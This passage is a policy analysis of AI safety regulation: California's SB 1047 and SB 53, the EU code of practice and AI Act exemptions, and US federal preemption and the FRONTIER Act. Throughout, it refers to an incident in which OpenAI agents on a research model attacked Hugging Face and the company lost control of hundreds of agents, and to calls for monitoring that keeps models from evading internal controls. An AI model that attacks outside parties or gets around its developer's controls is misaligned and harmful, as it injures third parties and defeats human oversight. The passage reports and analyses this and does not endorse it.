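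State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. It would at least have required OpenAI to hire an auditor from the start of 2026, months before the attack. A competent auditor might have noticed that OpenAI did not monitor its reinforcement learning runs. The outside investigators who studied the attack had to accept OpenAI's terms. They agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, and they examined 18 days of activity, although the company had seen irregularities in May. An auditor required by law would have less reason to accept such limits.

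### Europe's exemption for research

The European code of practice deals more directly with this kind of incident, because companies that sign it promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within days. The first signatories in 2025 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty.

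A company that does not sign the code must still obey the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. Signing is weak evidence that a developer changed its conduct, because it offers a clearer path to compliance and most signatories that train frontier models already had safety frameworks. The code did lead to some new paperwork, since OpenAI wrote its May framework partly to satisfy it.

The attack on Hugging Face raises the question of whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers think this exemption applies to the companies' internal tests. OpenAI's agents ran mainly on a research model, which supports the lawyers' view.

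The act's wording also supports the Commission, because it requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI would reply that it never meant to test its agents on a real company. If internal models are exempt, any developer can avoid European duties by not releasing its most dangerous model, even while agents running on that model attack outsiders.

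By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report from December 4, said the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. An investigation would not establish that either company broke the law, and the Commission may find it easier to examine the models they have already released. But a possible fine of 3 percent of turnover gives the companies a much stronger reason to cooperate than anything in SB 53.

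### Changes in testing, releases and spending

OpenAI made its most expensive recent changes after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had found Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. OpenAI said that tightening the security of its training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and used a meaningful amount of computing power.

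OpenAI had plenty of reasons besides SB 53 to change its conduct in these ways. It had just lost control of hundreds of agents, and its own Preparedness Framework called for more security once a model reached the critical level. The law may have given that threshold more force, because since January a large developer can be fined for ignoring its framework. Only people inside the company could say whether the possibility of a $1 million fine affected the decision.

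The other changes are easier to connect to the laws but less burdensome for developers. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote compliance documents, and developers had to set up anonymous channels for employees to report dangers. Soon after SB 53 began to require regular summaries of internal risks, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. The timing suggests the law may have prompted this promise, though Anthropic also needed something to replace the stricter commitments it was dropping.

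OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger measures to keep models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

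A company that has already paid for such monitoring benefits when its rivals have to pay for it too. Some rivals may be less able to afford it, so OpenAI's request could protect its market position. The request is also what we would expect from a developer in a collective action problem. California's lawmakers can judge the proposal without knowing which motive is stronger, because monitoring dangerous agents would protect outsiders either way.

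A proper study would measure the same things before and after January 2026, such as the length of safety tests, the share of training runs that a company monitors, and the computing power it devotes to safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues' scores for 16 companies at the end of 2024 could serve as a baseline for published evidence, since other researchers could repeat their 30 questions. Even then, the law's effect would be hard to isolate. SB 53 applied to every large American frontier developer on the same day, so researchers have no similar group of companies outside the law for comparison. Developers below the revenue threshold are much smaller, and those in China face different pressures.

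### Federal preemption and the FRONTIER Act

Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law, but has so far declined. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

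The Trump administration then tried to discourage state laws by executive order. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge those he considered too burdensome and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that this effort had stalled in the courts. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so developers still have to comply with SB 53. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, Gallagher notes.

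The most developed federal proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which critics said amounted to eliminating them.

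The federal rules in the draft are in some respects stricter than the state laws they would displace. Independent auditors, licensed through a Commerce Department centre, would check large developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million. That is slightly more than the $360 million fine needed to deter the developer in the earlier example if the regulator caught half of all violations. The auditing duties and the limits on the states would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

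Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five co-sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform national standards for disclosure, audits, incident reports and risk assessments. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the pieces for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

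The November elections changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also widen the duty to report incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

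Trahan's version would let California respond to the next attack by requiring more monitoring. The June draft would have prevented this by making a federal rule both the minimum and the maximum for how companies build models. Under Trahan's version, developers would lose some of the uniformity they want, since states could add duties, but they would still get a national minimum that no American competitor could avoid. State lawmakers could also experiment with stronger rules while Congress decided whether to adopt them.
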